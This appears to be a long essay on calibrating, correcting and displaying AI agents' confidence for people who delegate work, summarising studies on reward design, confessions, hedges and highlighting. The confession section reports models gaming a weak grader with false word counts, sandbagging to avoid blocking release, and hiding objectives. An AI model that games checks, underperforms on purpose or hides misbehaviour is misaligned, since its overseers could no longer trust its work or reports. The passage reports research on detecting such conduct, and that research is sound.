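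## Can the report be corrected before the delegator sees it?

Few delegators will keep the log they need to discount an agent's confidence well, so it would help if someone else corrected the report first. The developer can train the agent to report more accurately. The provider can correct the agent's scores in software before showing them. An interface can also adjust a score for the way people tend to misread probabilities. Software can bring scores into line with the success rate for much less money than training, but only training can make them better at separating successes from failures.

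### Rewarding confidence against outcomes

Earlier calibration rewards dealt with single answers. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward based on the Brier score, and David Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach a model to state calibrated confidence. A grader can mark a single answer immediately, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether the task worked.

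In October 2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* described a way to reward an agent's confidence against the final outcome. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the whole task. It attempted each training task six times. When an attempt ended, every confidence report $c$ from that attempt earned

$$1-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A report of 80% during a failed attempt earned 0.36, and a report of 20% earned 0.96. Training then made outputs more likely if they scored above the average for that task. Like the scoring rules described earlier, this reward is highest on average when the agent reports its true chance.

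An agent could earn full marks for its reports by failing on purpose and always reporting 0%, so the training also rewarded success. Leaving aside small bonuses for the format and spread of the reports, an honest agent with a chance $p$ of success can expect

$$p + \bigl[1-p(1-p)\bigr] = 1+p^2,$$

which is highest when it always succeeds. In the main tests, the agent completed about 20% of its tasks both before and after training.

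Those tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Before training, the agent's reported confidence averaged 48%, but only 6% of the reports came from attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts ran longer, so they produced more reports. Four versions of the training lowered the average to 8–16% and the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.05–0.12.

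Most of that improvement required no insight into particular tasks. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. A provider could have achieved nearly as much by correcting the agents' stated confidence in software.

The gain in discrimination is more valuable, because software can't supply it. The untrained agent's first report was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in one test with random variation in its output switched off. Training raised the AUROC of the first reports from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent makes its first report before it sees the result of any action, so it had learned to recognise from the outset some of the tasks it would fail. Among reports from the first three steps, 56% to 66% of the most confident tenth came from successful attempts,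 up from 49% before training.

The training didn't clearly help the agent tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same chore. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it helped a little over the first three steps, but the benefit disappeared over whole attempts. An engineer could therefore use such reports to decide which tasks to delegate, but she would learn less from them about whether a particular attempt had gone wrong.

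The evidence comes from small models in simple text environments. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved, from 0.70 to 0.73, but it was tested on few tasks. Live tests on a simulated shopping site produced too few successes to judge. The commercial agents of late 2026 are far more capable, and it is unclear whether they would gain as much. Their developers would also need a reliable test of success. If the grader accepts broken patches, this reward trains the agent to predict what the grader will accept.

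### Training models to confess

Developers can also train agents to give more honest work reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. An admission never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model can cheat on a task, admit it, and still be rewarded for both the answer and the confession.

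In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all its responses. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because some responses followed the instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader often accepted the labels. The model's confession reported that the counts were wrong. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the bad letters, but the model confessed to a growing share of them, reaching nearly 100%, even though an equally weak grader scored the confessions.

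Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model can earn more reward by confessing honestly, even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Lying about this in the confession might also work half the time, but an admission with evidence is easy to write and easy to verify. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

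This argument works best for deliberate shortcuts. A grader can quickly check an admission that points to one fault, but checking a claim that there are no faults is as hard as checking the work. The model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected, and OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion. The agents that overrated their own patches in earlier tests may have been confused in the same way. To catch such errors, an engineer still needs a check against evidence, such as a bug-hunting review or FaithDetector.

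Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Before the training, a model that had misbehaved often said it was unsure whether it had failed an objective. Afterward, it was more likely to say plainly that it had. This change could reflect clearer or more thorough reports as much as greater honesty. On one test, confessions seemed to get worse. The model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so deliberately, to stay below a score that would have stopped its release.

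Related methods have also had good results. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spilling the Beans* that models trained to admit factual errors also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this training caused more factual mistakes on similar questions, so developers have to test the work as well as the reports.

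A provider could show the confession next to the ordinary work report. But it would have to keep users' ratings out of the training, because penalties for admitting gaps can teach a model to hide them.

### Correcting scores in software

A provider can correct an agent's confidence scores in software without changing the agent. The provider collects past confidence reports and their outcomes, fits a correction such as the straight line in log-odds described earlier, and applies it to each new report before anyone sees it. A provider with thousands of users can gather more outcomes in a day than one engineer sees in a year.

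With that much data, the provider can use more flexible corrections than a straight line. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report never means a lower chance of success, and it fits a rising staircase to the outcomes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a program that predicted rain in Australia from about 145,000 daily records. The researchers trained the program on 80% of the records and used the rest to fit and test the corrections. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.008. The program's accuracy stayed at about 80%, since a correction can't improve the predictions. With few outcomes, isotonic regression tends to fit chance patterns, so the straight line is safer for a new agent.

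Customers may accept work that is wrong, so the provider should check success with hidden tests or pay experts to audit a random sample. It should also test the correction on later tasks from customers whose records it didn't use for fitting. Otherwise, near-copies of the same task may appear in both the fitting and test data and make the correction look more accurate than it is.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, shows why agents need such a correction and why one correction won't do for every kind of task. The study tested five models on shopping tasks, household chores and REAL, a set of simulations of 11 real websites. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the tests, always because it was overconfident. Its final confidence report still ranked tasks well in two of the environments:

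| Environment | GPT-5.1's AUROC across three ways of asking |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Household chores | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Simulated websites | 0.42 to 0.73 |

Matsnev concludes that the scores are useful for ranking tasks but can't be read as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. On the websites, even the ranking was unreliable.

DeepSeek-v3.2 shows why each kind of task needs its own correction. With one way of asking for its confidence, it completed 71% of the household chores, and its average confidence had a calibration error of 0.09. On the website tasks, it completed 2% and the error was 0.80. A correction fitted to the chores would have barely changed the website scores, leaving most of that error in place.

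A high AUROC can also mislead a provider. When Matsnev took the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's confidence over all the steps of a chore, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the model's confidence with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, and the combined score mostly reflected the number of steps. Similarly, in two of the three tests on recorded attempts in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the step number and length of the output predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. A provider should therefore check that its corrected score predicts success better than a count of steps, which the engineer can see for herself.

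Before users see any scores from a new model, the provider can run the model on old tasks with known outcomes and fit a new correction. It should then compare the corrected scores with new audits every few weeks and refit the correction if the scores drift. Until a kind of task has enough outcomes of its own, the provider can base the correction partly on similar tasks. These steps are routine, but the provider usually earns more when people delegate more, so it has an incentive to leave the scores too high. Publishing the test results would let customers check for this.

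### When the request is the problem

A corrected score still doesn't show the delegator why the agent is unsure. An agent might report 50% because a bug is hard, or because the engineer didn't say which login method she meant. In the first case the engineer might plan a careful check, but in the second she only needs to name the method.

Matsnev asked agents for two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. An agent had to ask for clarification if it rated the incompleteness at 0.5 or more. To test this, Matsnev removed details such as colour from half of the shopping requests. With a single confidence score, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 30% of the incomplete requests. With two numbers, it asked on 83% of them, and the share of its questions that were warranted rose from 63% to 69%. GPT-5.1 hardly improved, going from 9% to 11% of the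 incomplete requests.

Asking agents for more reports may lower their completion rate. Across all models and tests, agents completed an average of 28.6% of tasks when they gave one number and didn't keep it in view, and 27.0% when they gave two and kept them in view. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents using their reasoning on the reports instead of the task. A gap that small could be due to chance, but a provider should measure it before adding more questions.

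### Adjusting for how readers weigh probabilities

Even a perfectly calibrated score may not lead to the right decision if people misread it. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, includes a curve for how heavily people weigh a stated probability $p$:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Nizri and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At that value, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. An interface would have to show about 91% to convey an 80% chance.

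In one test, 150 people each saw rain forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second test, another 175 people judged loan applications before and after seeing a program's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Different groups saw the original predictions, calibrated predictions, or predictions adjusted with the curve.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. In both experiments, decisions followed them significantly more closely with both calibration and the curve than with calibration alone. People's stated trust didn't differ significantly between these groups.

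Correcting an agent's scores may still be worthwhile, despite the small effect of calibration on people using rain forecasts. The original forecasts were off by only 9 points on average, so correcting them made little noticeable difference. GPT-5.1's scores were off by 24 to 66 points in Matsnev's tests. An engineer is much more likely to change her decision when a score drops from 90% to 40% than when it drops by 9 points.

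The evidence for the curve is also limited because Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the predictions, not the quality of the decisions. Someone can follow a forecast more closely and still cancel on the wrong days. They also used one value of $\gamma$ for everyone and suggest that future versions could fit it to particular users or kinds of decision.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

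*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured the quality of people's answers. Participants dated paintings, identified cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. They answered each question, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, and could then revise their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was close to calibrated.

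The researchers first modelled how people responded to advice. People changed their answers only about half the time, so the researchers looked for a way of restating the confidence that would lead to better final answers. Their formula has the same form as the delegator's discount but raises the figure:

$$\text{logit}(\text{shown confidence}) = \alpha\cdot\text{logit}(\text{calibrated confidence})+\beta.$$

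With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, for example, the interface would show a 50% chance as 73% and a 70% chance as 86%.

In the experiments that followed, about half the participants on each task saw the inflated confidence figures. Among British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated figures than with the originals. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Americans also did better on nearly all of the four tasks, and the combined improvement was statistically significant.

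The inflated figures helped because people were underusing an adviser more accurate than they were. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. If the adviser had been less accurate than the people it advised, inflating the figures would have done harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, and they acknowledge that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use.

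Inflating the figure would be particularly unsuitable for delegators, who compare it with the costs of a task. At the costs used earlier, an engineer should check any patch with less than an 83% chance of working. If the interface showed a 70% chance as 86%, she would skip the check, and her average payoff would be 60 instead of 68. If a missed failure would also lock out customers, at a further cost of 100, her payoff would fall to 30. A colleague who discounts 86% to 70% would make the right choice from the same display. The provider doesn't know which of them is reading the figure, so it can't adjust the figure to suit each one.

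The benefit could also fade as people learn. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, but they never found out whether a particular answer was correct. In the dots experiment described earlier, people who saw every result learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Readers who learned to make the same correction would cancel out the inflation. If the provider then refitted its formula to these more sceptical readers, it would have to exaggerate further, and the readers would have more to correct. They might also stop trusting the agent's sound work, since people in the city-photograph experiment trusted an AI's answers less once they learned its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

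### Double discounting

Honest corrections can go wrong too, if the reader doesn't know about them. Suppose the engineer has used the agent with the invented record for months, and has learned to apply the discount with $b=-1.6$ and $w=0.6$. The provider then starts correcting the scores with the same formula but doesn't announce it. She applies her discount to numbers that are already right:

| Agent's original report | Score the interface shows | Engineer's estimate after her own discount | Right choice | Her choice |
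|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 15% | Do the task herself | Do the task herself |
| 99% | 76% | 29% | Delegate and check | Do the task herself |
| 99.9% | 93% | 48% | Delegate without checking | Do the task herself |

She now keeps all of these tasks. When the true chance is 76%, delegating a task with a check would be worth 70 to her and doing it herself is worth 60, so she gives up 10. When the true chance is 93%, she gives up 23. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because she no longer sees how the agent would do on the tasks she keeps.

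The opposite mistake can be worse. If she believes the provider has corrected a score when it hasn't, she takes an uncorrected 99% to mean a 99% chance of success, when the true chance is 76%. She then skips the check and gets 66 on average instead of 70, or only 42 if she loses a further 100 whenever she misses a failure.

Few readers use a formula to discount an agent's stated confidence, but a vague sense that AI exaggerates can lead them to discount it anyway. If the provider corrected the scores but left up a general warning that the agent may be overconfident, readers would be even more likely to discount the corrected scores again.

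A second correction is sometimes right. The provider's figures describe its customers' tasks as a whole, and the agent may succeed less often for an engineer whose codebase is unusually old and tangled. She should fit her own discount to the scores she sees. If those scores are already right for her work, a long enough log will give an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, which leaves them nearly unchanged. If the provider changes its correction, her log stops being useful unless the provider also gives her the original reports so that she can refit.

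The display must therefore show whether the provider has corrected the score. It should also show the kind of task and the agent version the correction is based on, and alert the engineer when either changes, so that she knows when to stop using her old discount.

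## How should an agent's confidence be shown?

Even after a provider has corrected an agent's confidence, a delegator usually reads it inside a longer message, and how that message is written affects how much of it she believes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people and three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw.

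People consistently overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, but people's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore gave people less than half of the improvement over chance that the internal confidence could have given them.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the length didn't help them spot wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. An engineer may likewise trust a patch more because its work report is long.

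Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two already matched, such as those where the model wrote "I am not sure" and its internal confidence was low. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the models are now old.

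Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they knew too little to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. An engineer who doubts a patch has better options, since she can test it or write her own. But wording that matches the agent's confidence can help her only if that confidence helps separate good patches from bad ones. The confidence of the coding agents described earlier barely distinguished the two, so matching their wording to it would have added little.

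### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied two ways of hedging. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up online. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

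People who saw no hedges got 64% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 73% and those who saw impersonal ones got 68%, though only the first gain was statistically significant. People without the AI got 74%, about the same as the first-person group. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
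|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only how people judged the answers that contained them. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the impersonal group did no better than people who never saw a hedge. People in the first-person group caught more errors even in unhedged answers, perhaps because "I'm not sure" made them doubt the whole system. The breakdown in the table is exploratory, so that difference could be due to chance. But people in the first-person group were significantly less willing to use the AI again than people who saw impersonal hedges or none. They were also more likely than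 the impersonal group to blame the hedges on the AI's limitations (21% against 7%).

The hedges helped partly because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. Hedges with those effects, if placed at random, would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. A provider with a more accurate agent should therefore attach hedges to the work most likely to be wrong, rather than to everything.

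### Warnings and marks

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a warning about everything an AI writes with a mark on the part most likely to be wrong. In the trial, 400 people answered two logic problems from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic problems right half the time.

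Some people saw the advice as it was. Others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, or with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A final group saw an argument that left out the answer, so they had to work it out. On the logic problems, people whose first answer differed from the AI's responded as follows:

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
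|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced over-reliance. They also seem to have raised under-reliance, although the increase on the logic problems could be due to chance. The evidence from the jars is stronger, because the share of people who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67% when the advice left out the final number.

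An intervention can have both effects if it makes people more doubtful without showing them which advice to doubt. People follow advice that seems convincing enough, and a prompt to be careful makes them need more convincing about all advice, so they reject some that is right. Requiring extra effort can do the same, because people may ignore even good advice if it takes too long to work out.

Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the figures for highlighting hold, and 100 people each get advice that differs from their own answer. If half of the advice is right, highlighting prevents nine people from accepting wrong advice and leads seven to reject right advice. If 80% is right, it prevents about four people from accepting wrong advice and leads 11 to reject right advice. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at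 least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

On the logic problems, the disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, and it took people little extra time. It didn't significantly improve that ratio for the jars, and the researchers didn't adjust for making several comparisons. No group's final accuracy on the logic problems differed significantly from that of the group given unchanged advice. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it, much as users tune out repeated permission prompts.

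Highlighting worked far better in an experiment on search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using measurements from an AI search tool. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence numbers highlighted in red, and the last saw both low-confidence numbers in red and high-confidence numbers in green. All groups did well on the two easy comparisons. On a third comparison, where the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% with both colours.

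The colour highlighting helped because it prompted people to ask again. Among people who had highlighting and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked again on the second task, when the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was often wrong.

The experiment made this unusually easy. The researchers made the errors fall on low-confidence numbers and gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. In the logic problems, by contrast, a highlighted word might just have been an unusual word choice, and people had nothing to look up.

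Marking uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking it on individual words made people agree with an AI more often without helping them detect its errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were correct. Marking uncertain relationships in the text led people to click fewer links and search the web less. A coding agent should therefore mark uncertainty on whole claims, such as "expired sessions now work", and say how to test each one.

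### Choices the agent made unasked

A delegator can also be unhappy with work that contains no errors, because an agent has to fill the gaps in her instructions and may choose options she would have rejected. She can't see these choices from a confidence percentage. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested ways of showing them.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel built at Google DeepMind. While an agent works, the panel lists choices the agent has made without instructions. For example, an agent building a website for shared meals might pick a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring. The panel also suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss the choices and ideas with a second assistant that can't change the work.

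Sixteen employees of a technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, making either videos or small web tools. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved in the agent's work, and six of them noticed unwanted choices while the agent was still running. But their median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale when they used Sidecar.

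Some of that effort was wasted. One designer wanted to know about spacing and fonts, but saw choices about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but felt caught in a loop when new suggestions arrived while he was still considering the last one. The study didn't measure whether the finished work was better, and five people said novelty was part of the appeal.

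In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues at the University of Washington measured what 48 novice analysts concluded about two questions that data could answer differently depending on the method, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, participants saw a single defensible analysis. For the other, they saw three or nine, in a chart that showed which choices led to which result.

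People who saw a single analysis, which always had the lowest or highest result of the whole set, moved strongly towards it. When people saw several analyses, the weight they gave to an extreme result fell by 0.28, on the scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it. Their conclusions also ended closer to the middle of the defensible results. But the range of values they considered plausible hardly widened, so they seem to have changed their answer more than their certainty.

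People took 138 seconds longer on average when they saw the alternatives, and they found the task harder. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three. The benefit would probably be smaller with an agent that usually picks a typical method, since this experiment deliberately showed extremes. Experts had written the alternatives in advance, but an agent would have to generate them itself, and the researchers didn't measure what resources that would take.

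Still, two minutes is little time to spend when the choice could reverse a conclusion, and people are unlikely to think of the alternatives on their own. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model. An agent could show two or three choices that would change the result, at the level of detail the delegator cares about, and leave the rest in a log.

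Showing people an agent's choices can make them delegate more without improving their judgment. In *Atlas* (2026), researchers who used agents said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One of them followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent listed the options with reasons. If the recommendation comes first, the list may only make it more persuasive. Showing the options before the recommendation might help, but this proposal is untested.

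### Percentages, track records, ranges and linked claims

| Format | Example | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | "90%" | In many experiments, with mixed results |
| Track record | "Of 50 similar tasks reported at 90%, 22 succeeded" | A reasonable proposal, with indirect evidence |
| Range | "31% to 58%" | Related charts tested, but for house prices |
| Linked claim | "The login tests pass (open the log)" | Partly, with weak results |

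A bare percentage is quick to read and can help when it is informative, as it did for the pilots with the icing aid. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but also warn that even experts often misread numbers and charts. Explaining a number may not change its effect much. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

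The track record in the table lets the reader discount the agent's confidence without knowing any formula. She can see that when the agent stated 90% confidence, it succeeded 44% of the time. She can also see how much evidence there is, which matters because 4 successes in 9 attempts would give the same percentage but much less assurance.

None of the experiments described here tested such a display. The closest evidence is discouraging, because people judging ages from photographs responded to an AI's verdicts the same way whether or not they had learned its accuracy beforehand. But they learned only its overall accuracy, not how often it was right at a given level of confidence. A provider could also make its agent look more accurate by counting easy tasks as "similar", so the display should let the reader open the list of tasks counted.

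The range in the table is the 95% interval for 22 successes in 50 tasks. For a single decision, the engineer should act on her best estimate, 44%, however wide the range is, because her average payoff rises in a straight line with the chance of success. She can use the range to judge whether more outcomes might change her policy. Here it includes the 50% cut-off for delegating but is well below the 83% cut-off for skipping a check. More data could therefore change whether she delegates such tasks, but is unlikely to show that she can stop checking them. The charts that researchers tested for house prices used dots to show how likely each price was, and Kim and colleagues report that these charts made people slow down and think analytically.

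Linking a claim to its evidence helps only if someone opens the link. Participants in the medical experiment said they had relied on the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. One participant said a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI. A work report full of links could similarly reassure an engineer who reads none of them.

Making evidence easier to inspect isn't always enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking an agent's output, which also listed the agent's assumptions. People who found an error found it faster, but the interface barely improved people's ability to tell right output from wrong (by 0.18 standard deviations). Their confidence rose most, by 0.85, when they accepted output that was wrong. Links to the evidence are still worth including, because a colleague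 or an automated checker can use them to catch false claims. They should lead to the exact test result, since few people will search a long log.

### A display for a finished coding task

Suppose the agent has finished repairing the engineer's login service and reports 90% confidence. Using the invented track record above, the interface could show her this:

| Line | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
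| Chance that the fix works | 44%, already corrected |
| Basis | 22 of 50 similar finished fixes worked when this version of the agent reported about 90%. Engineers checked all 50. (Open the list) |
| Established | All 41 existing login tests pass. (Open the result) |
| Not checked | Whether people with expired sessions can log in. The tests used a stand-in for the real session database. |
| Chosen without asking | People stay logged in on other devices after changing their password. (Change this) |
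| Cheapest useful check | Log in to the test server with an expired session: 12 minutes. This would have exposed 24 of the 28 past failures. |

The display includes the words "already corrected" so that she doesn't apply her own discount. The agent's original 90% appears only as part of the basis, because a reader who saw the two figures side by side might settle on a number in between. The display is short and lists what the agent didn't check directly below what it did, so that 41 passing tests don't look like proof that the fix works. Nobody has tested this combination, so a team should first try it on old tasks with known outcomes.

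At a 44% chance of success, the engineer wouldn't have delegated this task under the figures used earlier. But the agent has already done the work, and she can't recover the 10 she spent on delegating. Discarding the patch and writing her own is now worth 60 to her. Using the patch unchecked is worth 44 on average, and checking it fully is worth 67.6, after subtracting 10 for the check. A finished patch is therefore worth checking if its chance of success is above 25%, even though she needed 50% to delegate the task.

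The 12-minute login test is better still. Running the 41 tests again would cost less, but they would almost certainly pass again, and a check is useful only if its result could change what she does. Suppose the login test costs 2 and every working fix passes it. If the patch fails, she writes her own. If it passes, only the 22 successes and 4 of the failures in the record remain comparable, so the chance that the fix works rises to 22 in 26, or 85%, just above her 83% cut-off for using a patch without a full check. The whole plan is worth 70.8. If a missed failure would also lock out customers, at a further cost of 100, the cut-off rises to 94%, and she should do the full check even after the test passes.

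## When should the report be hidden?

A display like the one for the login service is worth having only if the engineer decides better with the agent's confidence in front of her than without it. Otherwise, the provider should hide the score. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, turn this rule into something that researchers can measure. They define the value of information as the amount by which showing something reduces a person's expected loss. For a task with visible features $x$,

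$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x)-r_1(x),$$

where $r_0$ is the expected loss when people decide without the information and $r_1$ is the expected loss when they have it. The loss can be the share of wrong decisions, or the money and effort that wrong decisions cost. If the value is negative, showing the information makes decisions worse.

Other work, including *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), often defines this value for a reader who uses information perfectly. The value can't fall below zero for that reader, because she can ignore anything that doesn't help. Real readers often can't ignore unhelpful information, so a provider has to measure what they actually do.

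### An agent that always reports 90%

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on 35%, and the engineer's costs are the same as before (40 to do a task worth 100, 10 to delegate it and 10 to check it). If she believes the report, she delegates without checking, because 90% is above her 83% cut-off. She expects to net 80 per task but averages 25. If she knows only the success rate, she does the work herself and nets 60, so believing the report leaves her 35 worse off per task.

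A different agent also succeeds on 35% of its tasks and states an average confidence of about 90%. But in every 100 tasks, it states 95% confidence on 30, of which 27 succeed, and 88% on the other 70, of which 8 succeed. A reader who takes these figures at face value delegates everything without checking, while one who discounts them correctly delegates only the 30 tasks rated 95%.

| Agent's reports | Payoff with the report hidden | Payoff if she believes it | Payoff if she discounts it correctly |
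|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| 95% on 30 tasks, 88% on 70 | 60 | 25 | 66 |

The second agent's reports are worth 6 per task to a reader who discounts them correctly and −35 to one who doesn't. A provider that had to treat all readers alike should show these raw scores only if more than about 85% of readers would discount them correctly.

Correcting the second agent's scores would be better than hiding them, because anyone who saw 90% and 11% instead of 95% and 88% could get 66. Hiding makes most sense for the first agent, whose reports don't separate success from failure. Correcting them would give 35% every time, so the provider might as well state that success rate once. The provider does have to state it, because an engineer who sees no score and assumes from the advertising that the agent nearly always succeeds will still get 25.

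### Learning when to show information

Showing information may also cost something, such as a medical test or the reader's attention. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore set a budget $B$, the largest share of cases in which a person can see the information. They prove that the best policy is to show it when its value is at least

$$\lambda^* = \max\{0,\;q_{1-B}\},$$

where $q_{1-B}$ is the value that only a share $B$ of cases exceed. With a budget of 30%, the policy picks the 30% of cases where the information helps most. If it helps in only 20% of cases, the policy shows it in those and leaves the rest of the budget unspent.

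The same person can't make the same decision afresh both with and without the information, so the researchers' method has different people judge each case under the two conditions. One model learns to predict people's errors without the information, and another predicts their errors with it. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated value of showing the information. The models also allow for people making different mistakes on different kinds of cases, such as fraudulent and legitimate emails. If the estimates are poor, the learned policy can do worse than never showing the information.

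They tested the method on existing records of people's judgements. On the emails, people were right about 79% of the time when working alone and 76% when they always saw an AI's answer. Showing the answer on only a selected minority of emails raised accuracy to about 81%. With blurry photographs, the AI's list of possible labels usually helped, raising accuracy from 77% to 85%. Showing the list selectively raised accuracy to 86%.

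A simpler policy showed the AI's answer on the hardest cases first. For emails, this never did better than hiding the answer in every case. Task difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer needs the agent's opinion, because she may find a task hard and also be easily misled by the agent.

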